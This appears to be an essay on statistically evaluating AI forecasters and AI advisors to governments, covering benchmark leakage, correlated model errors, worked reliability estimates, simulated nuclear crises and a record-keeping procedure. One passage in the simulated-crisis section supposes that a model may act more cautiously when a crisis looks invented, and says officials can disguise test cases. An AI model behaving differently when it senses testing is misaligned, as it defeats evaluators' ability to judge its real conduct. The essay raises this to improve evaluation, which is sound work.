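*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims about AI forecasters, describes a system that got a Brier score of 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. If leaks led the system to give perfect answers to 3% of the questions, that alone would explain its lead of 0.003.

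The share of affected questions could easily be larger than the share of affected search results. If the system read ten results for each question and the leaks were spread at random, about 15% of questions would have at least one. Most of these leaks may not have revealed the answer, so they don't prove that the lead was false. The developers also ran a live test, which avoids the problem, but its 64 markets were too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's.

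### Models that make the same mistakes

Different AI models often learn from similar data, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. In the study mentioned earlier, Kohli found that nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). At the average correlation between their errors, even an unlimited number of such judges would provide no more information than about 2.6 independent ones.

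All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 91% of these. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes, such as giving accurate judges more weight, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. The judges classified pairs of sentences, so the exact numbers may not apply to forecasts.

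Shared errors also affect comparisons between AI and people. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that 17 AI submissions were ahead of the superforecasters on dataset questions, but all 17 were compared with the same human score. If the superforecasters were unlucky, every model would look better. If the human score and each model's score are equally noisy, and the models' own luck is independent, any two comparisons have a correlation of 0.5. The 17 comparisons then provide about as much information as two independent ones. Any errors the models share would reduce that number further.

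Combining forecasts has had mixed results in live tests. In the venture tournament, averaging Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 Mini raised the correlation from 0.74 to 0.77, which wasn't a significant improvement, and combining all the models did worse than using Gemini alone. On Metaculus, the ten best bots scored −0.26 as a team in summer 2026, compared with −12.08 for all 274 bots. Larger groups include weaker forecasters as well as ones with correlated errors, so shared errors can't fully explain their worse results.

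A leader who consults several models gains the most from the first few. If the models' errors are as closely correlated as those of Kohli's judges, a second model adds about 0.4 of an independent opinion, while a ninth adds about 0.04.

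## Scoring an AI advisor to a head of government: a worked estimate

A head of government who asks an AI model about wars, treaties and budgets will see only a few results, compared with the hundreds that a forecasting tournament can provide. This section uses a hypothetical case to estimate how much those few results would reveal about the model's skill. Every number in the table is an assumption.

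| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Major decisions the AI advises on in a four-year term | 12 |
| Decisions resolved by the end of the term | 5 |
| Success rate of an average advisor | 50% |
| Standard deviation of true success rates between advisors | 5 percentage points |
| Average correlation between the luck in any two results | 0.1 |

The 5-point spread is half the one used for human advisors in the earlier examples. A government would probably choose among a few leading models, which learn from similar data, so they may differ less than people do.

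### What the decisions reveal

The variance from skill is 0.05², or 0.0025. With the five results available at the end of the term, the variance from luck would be 0.05 if they were independent, and the correlation multiplies it by 1.4. Reliability is therefore

0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.05 × 1.4) = 0.034

If the leader waits until all twelve decisions resolve, it rises to

0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.0208 × 2.1) = 0.054

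Twelve independent results would have a reliability of 0.11, so even this weak correlation halves the reliability of the full record. A reliability of 0.8 would take 400 independent decisions, or 133 years of advice at three decisions a year. With a correlation of 0.1, reliability cannot exceed 0.09, however many decisions are scored.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed spread of skill. The reliability of five results would be 0.125 if advisors differed by 10 points instead of 5, and below 0.01 if they differed by 2 points.

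The five results are also unlikely to be a fair sample of the twelve. A failed invasion can be obvious within weeks, while successful deterrence takes years to confirm. Suppose six of an average advisor's twelve decisions will eventually succeed, but failures are twice as likely as successes to resolve before the term ends. The five resolved decisions will include only 1.7 successes on average. A leader who compares this record with the 50% baseline will think an average advisor is poor.

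### Picking the better of two

Suppose two AI advisors have served in separate terms, so their luck is independent, and the leader prefers the one with the better record. The chance that this one is also the better advisor depends only on R, the reliability of the records.

Let X be the difference in skill between the two advisors and Y the difference between their records. If both follow normal curves, their correlation is √R. After scaling X and Y to have a standard deviation of 1, we can write

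Y = √R × X + √(1 − R) × Z

where Z is luck, unrelated to X. Plot X and Z as a point on a flat map. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. X is positive in one half of the map, and Y is positive in another half, turned from the first by an angle of arccos(√R). The signs of X and Y disagree only if the point falls in one of the two wedges between these halves, which together cover a share arccos(√R)/π of the circle. The chance that the better record belongs to the better advisor is therefore

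1 − arccos(√R)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(√R)/π

At R = 0.034, the chance that the advisor with the better record is the more skilled one is about 56%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. It rises to 57% with all twelve results from each advisor, and would be 85% at a reliability of 0.8. The formula ignores ties because it treats records as if they could take any value. With five successes or failures each, two equally skilled advisors would tie about one time in five.

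### Choosing without proof

As with Advisors A and B, the leader doesn't need proof to prefer the one with the better record, but the gain is small. The better of two random draws from a normal curve is on average 0.564 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing by record raises the expected success rate by 0.564 × √0.034 × 5, or about half a percentage point. Over twelve decisions, that is 0.06 extra successes, or one every 16 terms. Even a leader who knew for certain which advisor was better would gain only 2.8 points.

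Small gains can still matter when the stakes are high. If a successful decision is worth $10 billion more than a failed one, choosing an advisor by track record is worth about $630 million a term.

Suppose the current AI advisor succeeded in two decisions out of five and a rival succeeded in four. Shrinkage reduces the 40-point gap to 1.4 points, which is worth about 0.17 of a success, or $1.7 billion, over the next twelve decisions. Switching makes sense if the security checks, staff training and disruption would cost less than that. A leader who insisted on statistical significance first would almost never switch, and would give up gains like this one. The calculation assumes that all failures cost about the same, which would be badly wrong if one advisor carried a small risk of disaster that did not show in its good record.

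A leader using AI advisors may not have to choose between them. Asking a second model the same question costs little, and recording both models' forecasts of the same events makes the next comparison less noisy than one between advisors who served in different terms.

### Adding a forecasting record

The same AI model can also forecast hundreds of smaller events, such as whether a parliament will approve a budget by March. Suppose its forecasting record has a reliability of 0.8, which would take about 215 independent questions at the noise level of the Good Judgment Project. It would take more questions if AI models differ less in skill than the project's volunteers did.

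The forecasting record explains a share c²R of the variation in advisory skill, where c is the correlation between forecasting skill and advisory skill. The same formula applies to surgeons who do several kinds of operation.

| Evidence about the advisor | Share of variation in advisory skill explained | Chance of picking the better of two |
|---|---|---|
| 5 decisions, correlated at 0.1 | 0.034 | 56% |
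| 12 decisions, correlated at 0.1 | 0.054 | 57% |
| 12 independent decisions | 0.11 | 61% |
| Forecasting record, c = 0.2 | 0.03 | 56% |
| Forecasting record, c = 0.5 | 0.20 | 65% |
| 400 independent decisions | 0.80 | 85% |

If c is 0.5, the forecasts are as informative as 25 independent decisions, and more informative than any number of decisions correlated at 0.1. They are more informative than the five decisions whenever c is above about 0.21, so the leader needs to know roughly how closely skill at forecasting is related to skill at advising.

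### Do good forecasters give good advice?

Evidence about people suggests that the correlation is positive. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, gave superforecasters, ordinary forecasters and students tasks such as choosing which evidence would best settle a question. The superforecasters matched or beat the other groups on every standard of judgment. But these were short laboratory tasks, and the superforecasters' higher intelligence could explain why they did well at both the tasks and forecasting.

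In a larger study of over 20,000 British firms, *Do well managed firms make better forecasts?*, Bloom, Kawakubo and colleagues (2025) found that better-managed firms forecast both their own turnover and the country's economic output more accurately. A well-run firm might predict its own sales well just because it keeps good accounts, but that wouldn't help it much in predicting national output. However, the study links forecasting to everyday management, which is different from advising on a war.

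The nearest evidence for AI models comes from betting. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) scored models on 1,367 real events, mostly in sport, and calculated the returns from betting on their forecasts. Among the five models it highlighted, the best forecaster had the highest return and the worst had the lowest. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.7, but with only five models, chance would produce one at least that high about one time in nine. The paper applied the same betting rule to every model's forecasts, so it tested how valuable the forecasts were, not how well the models made decisions.

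When models chose their own bets, the link between forecast accuracy and profit disappeared. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models forecast all 104 matches and place imaginary bets of up to $100 on each. The models picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and their Brier scores were very close. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score by a tiny margin but lost 18% of the money it staked, while Grok gained 10%. Claude bet against the market's favourite 58% of the time, compared with 5% for Grok.

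This shows that models with nearly identical forecasts can make very different decisions, but it doesn't show which model decides best. Favourites did unusually well in that World Cup, and betting the same amount on the favourite in every match would also have gained 10%. If Claude's typical winning bet paid three times the stake, luck alone would give its return a standard error of at least 16 percentage points.

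A good Brier score can also hide errors that matter for a particular decision. *Probability Contracts* (2026) proves that the expected Brier score is an average of the losses from acting on a forecast, across many possible thresholds for action. A leader making one decision faces only one of those thresholds. Suppose evacuating an embassy would do a tenth as much harm as having the staff caught there in an attack, so the leader should evacuate if the chance of an attack is above 10%. The true chance is 12%. One advisor says 8% and another says 30%. The first has the better expected Brier score, but a leader who relied on it would keep the staff in the embassy, while a leader who relied on the second would get them out.

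Models can also fail to use information they have. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained simple statistical tools to read a model's estimates of hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy, from its internal calculations. Acting optimally on these estimates would have raised the models' winnings in about 95% of games. The main tests used fairly small models, which had to answer with a single letter in the repeated games, so a large model that reasons at length may make better use of its estimates. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked models as they reasoned through simple grid worlds and also found that some failures came from how they used information rather than from a lack of it.

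The most relevant difference may be between predicting what will happen and predicting what a decision would change. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) argues that epidemic forecasts extend current trends, whereas a government choosing a policy needs to know how the epidemic would develop under each option.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, tested this in a computer strategy game, where they could save a world and rerun it with and without a single change, such as adding to a civilisation's treasury or altering its attitude to a rival. They asked eleven models to predict the effects. Most predicted the direction of the effects better than chance, but in the main setting, nine of the eleven would have come closer to the true size of the effects by predicting no effect. They changed their forecasts about as much after trivial edits as after real ones. A model that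 made these errors when advising a government would greatly overstate what sanctions or a troop deployment could achieve. Li and colleagues also had models help agents play the game, and found that forecasting scores alone didn't identify which models gave useful advice.

None of these studies measures c for large government decisions. A value of 0.5 seems possible for advice that depends mainly on knowing what will happen, but c could be closer to 0.2 for advice that depends on how a rival would respond to each option. The leader should do the calculation with both values.

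### When the developer replaces the model

A human advisor may serve a whole term, but a developer may replace an AI model every few months. The leader then has to decide how far the old version's record applies to the new one.

If v is the correlation between the two versions' advisory skill, the old version's record explains v²R of the variation in the new version's skill. Suppose the developer releases a new version every six months, making seven replacements in a four-year term. If skill correlates at 0.9 between successive versions, the correlation between the first version and the last is 0.9⁷, or 0.48. If the first version gave the advice behind all five resolved decisions, those results explain only 0.008 of the variation in the last version's skill.

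There is little evidence on what v is. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran simulated nuclear crises between three models and noticed that they strongly resembled the "personalities" of an earlier generation in a different game. But two versions can share a style without being equally good. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), a study of how to combine models' forecasts with other sources, warns that past competence doesn't guarantee future reliability.

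Researchers could estimate v by giving old and new versions from many developers the same forecasting questions. But with only ten pairs, an estimate of 0.7 would have a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.9. Asking the new version about the old version's decisions would not help, because the new version's training data may include their outcomes.

The forecasting record is much easier to replace. A new version can answer 215 fresh questions on the day it arrives, and if they resolve within three months, the leader will have a current record before the next version appears. For decisions, the leader can give the old results less weight and raise the new version's expected success rate to allow for any general improvement between versions.

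As in the trading contests, results also depend on the model's instructions and software, so the government should record them along with the model's version.

### One model advising many governments

A popular model may advise several governments at once, which would produce results much faster. Suppose 20 governments each have five resolved decisions, making 100 in total. If luck were independent between governments, the combined record would have a reliability of 0.42, compared with 0.034 for one government's record.

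But the governments would face the same recessions and energy crises, and the model might repeat the same mistake for all of them. If luck in different governments' results has a correlation of 0.05, the reliability falls to 0.14. That would still be a big improvement, but the governments would have to share records that most of them keep secret. One wrong assumption in the model could also affect all 20 governments at once.

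When the model advises both sides of a dispute, we may be unable to judge its skill from the results. If one government's success is the other's failure, the model gets one success and one failure however good its advice is, so its success rate over a hundred such disputes would be 50%.

### Simulated crises

Researchers can put a model through as many invented crises as they like. Many recent studies have done this but have mostly measured how aggressive models are, not whether their choices work. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with a simulated 14-day crisis, in which agents chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to starting a conflict. All the models escalated at first, with no predictable pattern.

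The largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), put expert-written scenarios to eight models and asked every question five times. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something less extreme in others. A leader who asks such a question once may therefore get an answer that the model would not repeat.

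Consistency doesn't make advice good, either. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it can show how models differ but not which one a leader should trust. Jensen and colleagues also found that a model's behaviour in a crisis often didn't carry over to questions about arms control.

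Payne's simulation did have winners and losers. Each of three models played six games against each rival, and Claude Sonnet 4 had the best record, winning eight of its twelve. Against GPT-5.2 it won all three games without a deadline and lost all three with one. Two equally skilled players would produce a complete reversal like this, in either direction, about one time in 32. It could have appeared in any of three pairs of models, so it is suggestive but not strong evidence that the deadline made the difference. If it did, success in one kind of simulated crisis may be a poor predictor of success even in another simulated crisis.

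By the c² rule, if simulated success correlates at 0.3 with real advisory skill, even unlimited simulations can explain at most 9% of the variation in that skill. That happens to be the same limit as for an unlimited record of real decisions in the hypothetical case. If the correlation is below about 0.19, unlimited simulations explain less of the variation than the five real results do.

Some evidence suggests that part of what simulations measure carries over to the real world. Li and colleagues found that models' overall scores in their strategy game correlated with their places on real-world forecasting leaderboards. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a model play the participants in three foreign-policy experiments that other researchers had run with people. When the simulated participants worked in groups, changes to the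 scenario moved their decisions in the same direction as the human groups' in five of six comparisons, though the size of the effect could be wrong. Guessing each direction by coin toss would get at least five of the six right about 11% of the time.

Success in a simulation may not carry over fully to real decisions, because the simulation's designer decides what counts as winning and how the other side can react. Csaszar and colleagues argue that business simulations test performance against known payoffs, not foresight about uncertain outcomes. *WARBENCH* (2026), which uses 136 military scenarios, says that its simplifications limit how far its findings apply to real combat. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) uses exercises designed to train people and compares models' choices with those of human players. This comparison helps show whether a model behaves unusually, but the human players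 may have been wrong.

A model may also act more cautiously when a crisis appears invented than it would in a real one. Officials can make invented cases harder to identify by writing them in the same format as real briefing papers and mixing the two. Simulations are probably most useful for finding dangerous tendencies, especially in rare situations that a four-year record is unlikely to include. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in two runs out of five, that is important for the leader to know, however well simulation scores correlate with real success.

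### Advice the leader didn't follow

So far we have assumed that the leader follows every recommendation. Real leaders reject some advice and change much of the rest, so the results partly measure the leader's judgment.

Suppose an average advisor makes 100 recommendations, of which 50 would succeed. The leader rejects 20 of the 50 bad ones and accepts all the good ones. Of the 80 recommendations the leader follows, 50 succeed, a rate of 62.5%. The advisor appears to be 2.5 standard deviations better than average, entirely because of the leader. If a leader instead turns to the AI only when the human staff can't agree, the AI will get the hardest decisions and may look worse than it is.

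When the leader rejects the AI's advice, no one learns how it would have worked, but probabilities can recover some of the lost information. Suppose the AI recommends negotiation and gives a blockade a 30% chance of success, and the leader orders the blockade. The 30% forecast can still be scored against the outcome. The AI should therefore give a probability for every serious option, including those it advises against.

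When two advisors disagree and the leader thinks the choice is too close to call, the leader can toss a coin to decide whose advice to follow. This keeps the leader's judgment from favouring one advisor's record. The method suits minor, reversible decisions best, and few leaders would use it for decisions about war.

Putting advice into practice adds more noise. A sound plan for a ceasefire can fail because the army delays it. If officials record what the government did, they can at least avoid blaming the advisor for a plan that nobody carried out.

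### Keeping the record

A government that wanted to score an AI advisor could do so in six steps.

1. **Log the advice before the decision.** Officials record the question, the information the model received, its exact version and instructions, and its recommendation. They ask several times and keep every answer. If the advice is secret, they can deposit a sealed copy with an independent body, so that nobody can edit it later.
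2. **Log probabilities for each option.** Each forecast needs a date and a definition of success that leaves little room for argument. Some should resolve within months, to build up the forecasting record.
3. **State the prior.** Before seeing any results, officials write down the success rate they expect from an average advisor, how much advisors differ, how closely results are correlated, and how far old versions' records and forecasting skill carry over.
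4. **Record what the leader did.** The log shows whether the leader followed the advice, changed it or rejected it.
5. **Update on fixed dates.** Officials add every result that is due, good or bad, and list the decisions that are still unresolved. They count several results from one crisis as less than that many independent ones.
6. **Publish the estimate with its uncertainty.** The government gives a range and shows how it changes under different assumptions.

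Suppose the AI's advice succeeded in four of the five resolved decisions, the leader followed it each time, and its forecasting record is one standard deviation above average. With the assumptions used here, the published estimate would look like this:

| Evidence used | Estimated success rate | 95% interval | Chance of being better than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five decisions only | 51% | 41% to 61% | 58% |
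| Decisions and forecasts, c = 0.2 | 52% | 42% to 61% | 65% |
| Decisions and forecasts, c = 0.5 | 53% | 44% to 62% | 75% |

If advisors differ by 10 points instead of 5, the estimate from the decisions alone becomes 54%, with an interval from 35% to 72%. The government should publish both estimates, because nobody has measured how much advisors on such decisions differ.
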